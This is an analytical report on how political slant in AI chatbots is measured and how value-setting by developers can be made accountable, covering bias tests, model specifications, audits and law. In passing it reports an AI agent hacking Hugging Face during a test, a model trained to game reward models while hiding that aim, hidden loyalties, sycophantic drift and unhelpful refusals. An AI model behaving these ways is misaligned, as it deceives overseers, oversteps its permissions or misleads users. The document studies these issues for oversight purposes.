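People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so a more realistic test lets the model answer in its own words and then scores the text for one-sidedness. The *Washington Post* tested six models this way, recording whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reported the results on 24 June 2026.

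The percentages in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* are consistent with a set of 30 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 answers, both sides in five and only right-leaning arguments in one. The LessWrong post that repeated the test, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, also mentions 180 labels, which would be 30 per model.

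With so few questions, each score is uncertain. If $\hat p$ is the share of left-only answers and $n$ the number of questions, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Model | Left-leaning arguments only | Answers out of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
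| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 21 | 52% to 83% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 15 | 33% to 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 13 | 27% to 61% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 12 | 25% to 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 2 | 2% to 21% |

Claude and Grok differ by a single answer, which is no evidence that one is more slanted than the other. GPT-5.5 and Gemini clearly differ on this measure. The true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because the formula assumes a random sample of everything people might ask about politics, and the *Post*'s questions were not one.

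The measured slant depended heavily on the choice of questions. In the LessWrong replication, GPT-5.5's left-only share had already fallen to 34% without the newspaper's instructions on length and style. The author then kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. GPT-5.5's share fell to 15.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell to zero.

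However, a model can mention both sides and still favour one. The author had AI judges check the remaining answers for any preference at all, and they rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's and 29.5% of Claude's as leaning at least slightly left. GPT-5.5 therefore looks fairly balanced if the test only requires it to mention conservative arguments, but slanted if it must give them equal weight. Some of the questions were also slanted. One contrasted government control of college classes with academic freedom, which most conservatives would also claim to support.

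### Matched requests and the developers' own tests

Testers can measure political slant with matched requests, in which they ask a model to do the same task for two opposing sides, such as arguing for Democratic healthcare policy and then for Republican healthcare policy, and compare the quality of the two responses. This reduces the need to decide what a neutral answer looks like.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compared six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides, covering 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. A pair counts as even-handed if both responses are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's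 Llama 4 66%.

In the test, the Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. Since early 2024, Anthropic had also trained its models on traits close to what the test rewards, such as answering so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative.

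The choice of grader had less effect, but it mattered for Llama 4. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that when one response in a pair was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, Claude failed the pair, while GPT-5 sometimes passed it.

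A high score also doesn't show which political opinions a model will offer. A model could write excellent essays for both parties and still recommend the Democrat to anyone who asks how to vote. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, although Americans in the Stanford survey that Harrison describes saw xAI's earlier models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's.

OpenAI had published a different test a month earlier. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic phrased in five ways that range from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults:

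- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying it
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The older models, o3 and GPT-4o, averaged 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotional prompts from the liberal side made the answers least objective.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That number is hard to interpret because most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test also leaves out web search, which can bring in slant from the pages a model finds.

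Each company designed its own test, used its own model as the main grader and measured behaviour it was already training for. Such tests can show whether a company's new model is worse than its last one, but they are weak evidence that its models are fairer than a competitor's. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can rerun its test with a different grader.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) covers its work on political bias before the US midterm elections. Its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5 added multi-turn conversations about election integrity. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses in these conversations than Opus 4.8. But this test does not measure slant, because a model can refuse to help with voter fraud and still favour one party.

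Researchers can also vary the user instead of the request. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 general election and asked for voting advice. Changing a voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7. Voting advice should depend on policy views in this way, but all five models recommended the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. A test comparing essays for and against a position would have missed this pattern.

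### Role-play and longer conversations

Role-play tests give the model a decision to make. Khetan and Khetan (2026) wrote 20 four-stage scenarios for *PoliticsBench*, on subjects such as forming a union at work, and tested eight models on them. In each scenario, the model describes its reaction, weighs conflicting loyalties, names what it won't give up and then explains what it sacrificed. Three AI judges scored the responses for ten traits, five associated with liberals and five with conservatives, and the researchers combined these scores into a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

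Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its score varied so much between scenarios that the average was not significantly different from zero. Zero is not a reliable centre, however, because the judges scored a deliberately balanced answer at 15.5 and a clearly left-leaning one at 50.1. Claude's average of 24.8 is much closer to the balanced answer's score, while Llama's 38.6 is closer to the left-leaning answer's.

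The scenarios also push models to take sides. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' commitment to a position rose from 3.08 with direct questions to 4.47 in the scenarios. The scenarios can reveal preferences that a cautious answer hides, but an assistant that takes a side when a story requires it may not do so when someone asks for information. In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that simulated personas may add framing effects of their own.

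An ordinary writing task can change the values a model expresses. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to choose between pairs of countries or outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The task affected the choices far more than rewording the question did. All five models ranked richer countries higher with no context than they did on average across the tasks. Slant tests usually ask bare questions, so they may not show how a model will behave when someone asks it to write something.

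Conversation length also matters. Vetto ran conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user and found that models failed mainly by drifting towards the user's position under sustained pressure. Grok 4.3 met Vetto's standard in 72% of conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%. Gemini may give both sides in a short answer but still drift towards the user's position in a long argument, although Vetto's result depends on its own rules and AI judges.

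### What counts as neutral

All these tests need a baseline. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no perfect one exists, mainly because people disagree about what neutrality is and because bias enters a model through its training data, algorithms and interactions with users. They add that complete neutrality would not always be desirable. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so developers can still come closer to it.

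Researchers have proposed eight ways to approximate neutrality. Some apply to single answers: a model can, for example, refuse to answer, present a range of reasonable views or tell the user about a bias. Others apply to the whole system, such as publishing how it works. The last applies to the market, where models with different leanings could balance one another.

One could object that nobody can approximate something they can't define. The answer is that a developer can choose a stand-in, such as equal treatment, and measure progress towards it. The harder problem is that the possible stand-ins conflict. They recommend different answers to the question of whether the United States should keep the death penalty:

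| Baseline | What a neutral answer would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Lean towards keeping it, since most Americans have supported it for decades | The answer changes at the border, and majorities can be wrong |
| Expert evidence | Explain that research has not settled whether executions deter murder | It leaves the moral question open |
| Equal treatment | Give the best case for each side | It can make a weak factual claim look as good as a strong one |
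| Refusal | Decline to discuss it | The user learns nothing |

The entry on deterrence reflects the 2012 conclusion of a US National Research Council committee. Arguing against the death penalty, as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in the *Post*'s test, departs from all four baselines. On other questions, a one-sided answer can be right. The Decoder notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

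Evaluators also disagree about whether refusing to answer is a form of bias. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes, and describes this as a safeguard against politicisation. OpenAI would count the same behaviour as bias unless the model had a good reason to refuse. Refusing a quiz that demands a personal opinion seems reasonable, but refusing to explain the arguments about the death penalty would make a model less useful without making it fairer.

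Testers could combine expert evidence with equal treatment by using Hall's distinction between questions of fact and questions of value and reporting a separate score for each. With a single combined score, a developer could improve its result by treating a well-supported finding as one opinion among several. Even separate scores won't make the results politically neutral. According to the LessWrong post, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to prefer true statements and still found a modest left lean. The lean might reflect which facts have become politically disputed, or it might already have been present in the models or the training statements.

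### Showing that pressure moved a model

A slant score describes a model at one moment. To show that pressure changed the model, researchers need dated versions from before and after, a fixed set of questions, a comparison model that did not face the same pressure, and a known change that the developer made in response. The basic calculation subtracts the comparison model's change from the change in the model under pressure:

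$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose an official threatens a developer, and the share of left-only answers from its next model falls from 60% to 45%. If the share for a comparison model falls from 55% to 50% over the same period, the estimated effect of the threat is a drop of 10 percentage points, which is the developer's 15-point drop minus the comparison model's 5-point drop.

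Thirty questions would be far too few to detect this. If about half of each version's answers are left-only and the answers are independent, the estimate's margin of error is about 36 points either way. Cutting it to 10 points would take nearly 400 questions, although asking every version the same questions should reduce that number.

Finding a comparison model can be harder than writing the questions. The White House's order against "woke AI" applies to every developer that wants to sell language models to US agencies, so American competitors have all faced the same pressure. A foreign model avoids that problem but may change for other reasons. The best comparison may be another version of the same model. The *New York Times*' test of Grok comes closest to this design, with dated prompts and a business version for comparison.

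The other public evidence does not meet this standard. Brookings found that, apart from Grok, chatbots had not changed significantly in response to politics in Washington, and The Decoder concludes that Trump's campaign against "woke" models has not removed their left-leaning slant. But a model can still lean left after moving to the right, and the *Post* tested each model only once. The Decoder also infers that someone deliberately intervened in Grok, because its right-leaning answer on trans rights matches Musk's public position. That is possible, but the match doesn't show who changed what, or when.

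Regular measurements would help show whether a model's political slant is changing. Trakkr (2026) asks models the same questions many times with web search off and publishes dated results that show how much the answers vary between runs. These results are most useful if the grader also stays the same, since a new grader could make an unchanged model appear to change its slant. Researchers should also keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and save the answers because what counts as left-wing or right-wing changes. A model that supported birthright citizenship in both 2015 and 2026 might look more left-wing in the later year only because the Republican Party had moved.

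### Whether slanted answers change people's minds

A slanted answer does more political harm if it changes what people think or do. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted answers had this effect on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Some participants used a version of ChatGPT with hidden instructions to answer as a committed partisan of the left or right, and others used a neutral version. In one task, people gave their views on four unfamiliar subjects, such as a wildlife law from 1900, before and after talking to the model. In another, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

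People tended to move towards the model's side, even when it was not their own. Democrats who talked to a Republican-leaning model became much more likely to take Republican positions, and the reverse was true of Republicans, according to *The Economist*'s summary in Why Evolution Is True. Participants exchanged only about five messages with the model on average. But the instructions gave the models a much stronger slant than most commercial chatbots have, and people are easier to persuade on subjects they know little about. The experiment measured opinions straight after the conversation, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

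*Hidden Persuaders*, by Potter and colleagues (2024), comes closer to ordinary use. 935 registered American voters discussed the 2024 presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, yet about 20% of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him. Some may have reacted to accurate information rather than slant. A comparison with a more balanced model could have tested this.

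The effects of a conversation can last for weeks, at least when the model is trying to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Among participants contacted again a month after talking with GPT-4o, more than a third of the original effect remained. A model with an unintended slant will probably persuade less in one conversation than one told to argue a case, but people may talk to it every day.

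Chatbots can also change what people choose. In one experiment, a chatbot that promoted sponsored books almost tripled the share of readers who chose one. The result may not carry over to voting, because readers didn't have to overcome party loyalty to choose a book.

None of these political experiments followed people through months of ordinary use. Researchers could adapt the design of Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of sycophancy. They could randomly assign people to a current model or a version with a slightly different lean, let them ask about the news, and test their opinions and factual knowledge at the end. If opinions changed but knowledge didn't improve, the slant would be a more likely explanation than better information.

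## Rules and checks that make value-setting accountable

Outside tests can show that a model's political answers have changed, but usually only the developer's records can show who requested the change and who approved it. Some rules and checks disclose those records, and others can stop a bad change before release. The simplest measure is for developers to publish their specifications.

### What the specifications promise

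The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come instructions from OpenAI, then those of businesses that build on the model, then users' requests. Guidelines come last, and even hints from context can override them.

OpenAI's rule on politics is a default that users and businesses can change. On a moral question such as euthanasia, the model should describe the relevant laws and views without taking a side, but it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where views differ, it should give the best argument for each and allot space according to how widely people accept the view and how good the evidence for it is. These standards can conflict, because a popular view may have weak evidence. OpenAI also counts refusing to discuss a polarising subject as "itself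 a form of agenda". One of its examples of a violation is an answer about Tiananmen Square that describes the monuments and leaves out the massacre.

A business can turn off this objectivity. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI sets itself a stricter rule for ChatGPT, promising in its March 2026 account of the Spec never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose.

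OpenAI also limits how far the model may serve the company. The model must not pursue revenue, so if a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, it should say that the free plan may be enough. It should also write a critique of OpenAI if asked. But one of the three goals in the document's introduction is to protect OpenAI's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI says these goals are not direct instructions to the model, though they help settle ambiguous cases. They could also give the company a reason to rewrite a rule after a minister's threat or bad press.

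OpenAI promises to be open when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages or because of local laws. This partly meets what the Oversight Board wants from AI companies. The promise covers ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, but not products that businesses build on its models. OpenAI also forbids local versions to override any rule that ranks above a guideline, except to comply with the law. A government can therefore still change a model's answers by passing a law, and OpenAI promises only to tell users about the change.

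The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 has similar aims. Claude should be even-handed enough for people across the political spectrum to trust it, and should normally keep its opinions on contested political questions to itself. It should help with a critical news story about Anthropic as readily as with one about another company, although it may weigh the harm its own conduct could cause Anthropic. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The constitution covers the general Claude models but not every specialised one, so people outside government can't assume it applies to the models Anthropic builds for national security agencies.

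### How closely the models follow them

A published specification lets people tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a fault. If ChatGPT refused to criticise OpenAI, a user could point to the relevant example in the Model Spec and report a fault. The document can't show how often such faults happen, so OpenAI tests for them.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82%, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a fairly recent model, therefore failed nearly 80 conversations.

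The model that did the grading also got the highest score, which is a reason for caution, although its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is small enough to be chance. Some of the rise in scores since GPT-4o comes from judging that model by rules OpenAI wrote after training it. For political values, the main weakness is that each point gets fewer than three conversations on average. So few conversations might catch a model that ignores the objectivity rule, but they could not detect a modest lean on immigration. The conversations are also simple, everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model.

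OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of its specification. Training can teach a behaviour by accident, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A specification is therefore weakest against influences that nobody at the company chose, such as state media in the training text.

### One revision, seen from outside

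On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced the Model Spec with a version built around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

One of the changes concerns the duty to limit and report side effects, such as deleting files, spending money or sending emails while carrying out a task. In October 2025 this duty was a root rule. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's public change log, reports that it is now a user-level principle. If the levels still work as they did in 2025, a user or business can override the duty with an explicit instruction.

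There are decent reasons for such a change. Someone who tells a model to wipe a test server wants the side effect. The new text also gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on supporting human oversight. But the timing is awkward. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revision followed growing scrutiny of AI alignment, after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

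Anyone could learn that the rule had lost authority, but only by opening the change log or comparing the two versions. OpenAI's short notice, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions only that the update "revises guidance on controlling and communicating side effects". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. OpenAI keeps its old versions online, but since early 2025 it has not promised a blog post for every update, as its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains.

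Old versions also help readers follow slower changes. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults of May 2024. By October 2025, OpenAI was treating it as a violation if the model declined to argue with a user who wrote "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." People can date this shift in emphasis on political persuasion because OpenAI publishes the text.

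But nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped either change. The company invited comments on the new values in October 2026, after it had already released the revision. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change by forcing it to be explicit, which is partly right. A company that wants to drop a written promise has to do so in public, or break it in secret and risk a leak that exposes the contradiction. Publishing each proposed change a few weeks before it takes effect would take little effort and give people a chance to object.

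### System prompts and change logs

A developer can rewrite a system prompt overnight, so the public needs changes to prompts to be recorded faster than changes to specifications. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include a few prompt changes. An entry for 22 January 2026 announces a new system prompt meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, but does not print the prompt. A researcher who had saved earlier answers could test how the model's answers changed, but couldn't check whether the same edit contained a line about politics.

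xAI does publish the wording of Grok's prompts, yet in July 2025 it was running instructions that the published history lacked. A public prompt is therefore good evidence only if someone can confirm that it is the one in use. An auditor could do this with a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the fingerprints of the published prompt and the running prompt match, the texts are the same. The method would work against an owner's secret edit to the prompt, but would reveal nothing about training.

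Logs also show how long a mistake can last. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time in two settings and accidentally reduced it in a third, which it restored 25 days later. The error had nothing to do with values, but if a company can take that long to correct a setting that affects how well its product works, a small change in how the model describes a politician could last at least as long. Automatic monitoring can be quicker, but it catches only what the company has decided to measure. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because its tools had detected a rise in content flags.

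### Approval, records and employees who object

Internal approval can stop a change that a public log would only record. If software had required a colleague to approve each change to Grok's prompt, it would probably have prevented the unauthorised edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide".

OpenAI spreads decisions about the Model Spec more widely. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of the text. Staff from research, safety, legal, communications and global affairs give input. This makes it hard for one employee to insert a personal opinion unnoticed. It offers less protection against outside pressure, since a minister's complaint is likely to arrive through the legal or global affairs staff, who can argue for the requested change in good faith.

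An approval record should include a signature, the exact change, the reason for it, the name of anyone outside the team who asked for it, and the results of the same tests run before and after the change. An investigator could use this record to establish a link between a threat and a changed answer, which is almost impossible to do from public evidence.

Requiring approval constrains an owner least, because he can overrule or replace the people whose approval he needs. The record may survive his order, but the public will learn of it only if an employee comes forward, and the law offers that employee little protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects only those AI developers' staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a breach of the Act or a danger from a catastrophic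 risk, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

If an engineer learned that the owner had ordered the training team to make a model favour one candidate, California's newer law would not normally protect her for reporting it. The state's general whistleblower law might, because it protects employees who tell the authorities about what they reasonably believe is a breach of any law. But she would need grounds to think the secret steering was illegal, perhaps as consumer deception, and the Federal Trade Commission's draft on that subject is not settled law. A developer could remove the doubt by promising in its employment contracts not to punish anyone who tells a named outside body about undisclosed changes to a model's values.

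In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to act as whistleblowers on their own initiative. That seems wise for a system that can misunderstand what it reads, but it means people can't rely on the model to expose a secret instruction and have to do it themselves.

### Outside audits and hidden loyalty

An audit compares a developer's claims with its prompts, its training records and the model itself. Such audits are still rare for political values. Brookings objects that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's own bias tests can be gamed or whether anyone has audited them. It calls for a shared standard that third parties can use. The objection applies more to OpenAI's test, since Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions.

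The hardest thing to find is a hidden loyalty, where someone has trained a model to favour its owner or a government while it appears neutral. Auditors can look for one by comparing a model's responses to matched requests, such as requests to summarise equally serious scandals at the owner's company and at a rival. They can also compare how it treats different governments, and repeat the tests in several languages and while posing as journalists, officials or investors.

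The number of questions matters a great deal. If the loyalty affects a share $p$ of the answers to such questions, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen questions bring it out at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a hidden loyalty slants one answer in 500, an auditor who asks 300 random questions has a 45% chance of getting at least one slanted answer, and needs about 1,500 questions to raise that to 95%. The auditor must also recognise the slanted answer, and a single odd answer proves little because models make mistakes. If the behaviour depends on a particular phrase or date, random questions may never reveal it.

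Access to a model's training records and internals makes a big difference to an audit. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, hid this aim, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The hidden aim was not political and the model was not a commercial product, but auditors who test a chatbot through its website have much the same access as the fourth team.

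Audits can also fail because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can keep awkward subjects out of the contract, and because an audit of one version doesn't cover the next. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose independent bodies with a legal mandate to audit developers, citizen panels, and a veto for affected groups over high-risk uses. Nobody has tested their plan, which would take about six years to introduce. They admit that it has limited means of compelling powerful companies or governments, and that it's unclear how to identify a community's legitimate representatives.

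### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act covers values only indirectly. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of the training content, listing the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights. A reader might find a state newspaper's website on the list, but wouldn't see the many copies of its articles elsewhere. The list also doesn't show what instructions the company gave its raters.

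The Act also requires most companies to keep technical documentation that explains their key design choices and what they designed the model to optimise for, and the EU's AI Office can demand to see it. If a company had rewarded its model for answers that pleased the company's owner, accurate documentation would include this. But the public has no right to read the documentation, and regulators have little reason to ask for it unless they suspect a breach of the Act.

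Companies must also assess their most powerful models for "systemic risks". The EU's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks, which could cover a model that deceives voters on a large scale. An ordinary political lean would not be serious enough to count.

California's law covers safety, not values. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer could meet all these requirements while secretly training its model to praise the governor. Developers must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on severe harm, and neither law requires its reports to cover politics.

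Legislators could extend audits to political slant, but officials would then help decide what counts as slant, and the First Amendment would probably prevent such audits in the United States. A narrower, safer rule would require developers to publish their system prompts and any government requests to change a model's answers, leaving the public to judge those answers.

### Many models or one standard

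Competition is a different sort of check. If one developer gives in to pressure from an owner or official, users can switch to a model whose developer didn't. This only works if the models differ and users know how they differ.

Brookings tested two chatbots built for conservatives and found problems with both. Gab's Arya landed in the most right-wing category of a Pew Research Center quiz, but it contradicted itself on 42.5% of the questions when asked each one three times. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited a small set of conservative outlets but came out as liberal on both scales of the Political Compass Test, probably because it runs on a search engine from another company, Perplexity.

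Brookings opposes building models for one political side, arguing that they will further polarise people who already get their information from separate places. The worry is reasonable. Two neighbours arguing about a new tax can start from the same figures, but they may lose that common ground if each uses a chatbot that picks figures to suit their views.

The usual objection to a single standard is that it is easier to capture. If one committee decided what every chatbot may call neutral, a government, a lobby or a rich owner would need to win over only that committee, and any mistake would affect every chatbot at once. Competition doesn't remove the danger. Missouri's attorney general, for example, wrote to four developers about the same answer. But each company could still respond differently, and anyone comparing their models might notice the difference.

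The objection is stronger for questions of fact, such as last year's crime rate, because nobody benefits from a choice of models that disagree about them. The reply is stronger for questions of value, such as whether the death penalty is just, which no committee has the authority to settle. Brookings' shared standard could allow for that difference by specifying how models are measured but not what the result should be. Each developer would state its aim, and any qualified group could run the same test to see how close the developer came. More than one group should be able to run it, because a sole tester would become a target for capture.

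Users can also choose values within a single model, although the developer still sets the default. Infobae reports that under the October 2026 Model Spec, people can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not infer one from what they seem to want to hear. Under the Spec, the model may also use a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours when comparing job offers, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

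### Prompts for public services as a commons

A resident who asks a city's chatbot about a new bus lane can't choose the chatbot's values, because the city or its supplier wrote the prompt. The AI company controls the model, the supplier controls the prompt, and the city may have no record that connects an answer to either. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that communities maintain these prompts together in a public collection. Each prompt would carry a version number, the group that wrote it, the value it is meant to promote and a history of changes.

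The rules could be more or less strict. In an open collection, any registered contributor can propose a prompt. In a curated one, a maintainer checks each prompt, and each release must cover a minimum range of groups and places. The strictest form also lets a designated organisation, such as one that represents disabled people, block a prompt pending review. The maintainers must then review the prompt within a set time and record whether they accept, change or reject it.

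Mushkani compared a single author's prompt with collections of prompts from community groups in a large North American city. The groups supplied 443 prompts, which software expanded to 3,317. A language model then decided 50 invented disputes about streets and public spaces. It chose a compromise in 24% of cases with the single author's prompt, and in 48% to 52% with prompts from the open, curated and veto-enabled collections. Twelve people from six groups, such as seniors and religious minorities, used a seven-point scale to rate how acceptable the answers were to their own group. The average was 4.35 for the single author, 4.92 for the curated collection and 5.48 for the veto-enabled one. The veto raised the average, but the groups' ratings were closest together under the curated rules.

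The results show that the choice of prompts can change a public service's advice, but a trial with one model and twelve raters can't show how large the effect generally is. Compromise is also not always right, and a city with a legal duty to make a pavement accessible shouldn't accept less access to satisfy drivers. Mushkani recognises that other tasks may call for firmer decisions.

A commons would make it harder for a mayor or a contractor to slip a political instruction into a public chatbot, because the change would leave a public record. It could fail if a few organised groups did most of the writing, or if the city gave vetoes only to its allies. It also can't correct the underlying model's values, which the city has to accept.

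### Which response covers which pressure

None of these responses fully covers any of the pressures. In the table, "partial" means a response can reveal or limit the pressure under some conditions. The column on laws includes the duties under the EU, California and New York laws described above.

| Pressure | Specifications and public logs | Internal approval and staff reports | Outside audit | Disclosure laws | Competing models |
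|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State text in training data | None: nobody decided to add the view | None: there is no change to approve | Partial: answers can differ by language | Partial: the EU summary lists websites but misses copies | Partial: rivals may have used the same text |
| Content laws | Partial: OpenAI promises notice in its own products | Partial: staff can record a demand but not refuse a valid law | Partial: finds refusals, not always their cause | None: no duty to list government demands | Partial: a foreign model may escape the rule |
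| Government purchasing | Partial: an agency's version may follow other rules | Partial: records can show who asked | Partial: can compare agency and public versions | None: contract terms fall outside these laws | Partial: another developer can decline the contract |
| Official threats | Partial: show a changed rule, not the threat | Partial: staff hold the evidence but risk their jobs | Partial: needs internal records to show the cause | None: no duty to reveal a threat | Partial: one official can threaten several companies |
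| Owner's orders | Partial: an owner can use unpublished instructions | Partial: an owner can overrule approval, but staff may speak out | Partial: works best with access to training records | Partial: EU regulators can ask what the model optimises for | Partial: users can leave if they notice |
| Commercial incentives | Partial: a ban on revenue goals doesn't stop flattery | Partial: a failed test can block a release | Partial: can check for favoured products | Partial: the same EU file, closed to the public | Partial: customers punish only what they notice |
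| Public backlash | Partial: show whether a written rule changed | Partial: a review can slow a hasty fix | Partial: can test whether the fix spread to other subjects | None: no duty to explain the fix | Partial: critics can use another model |
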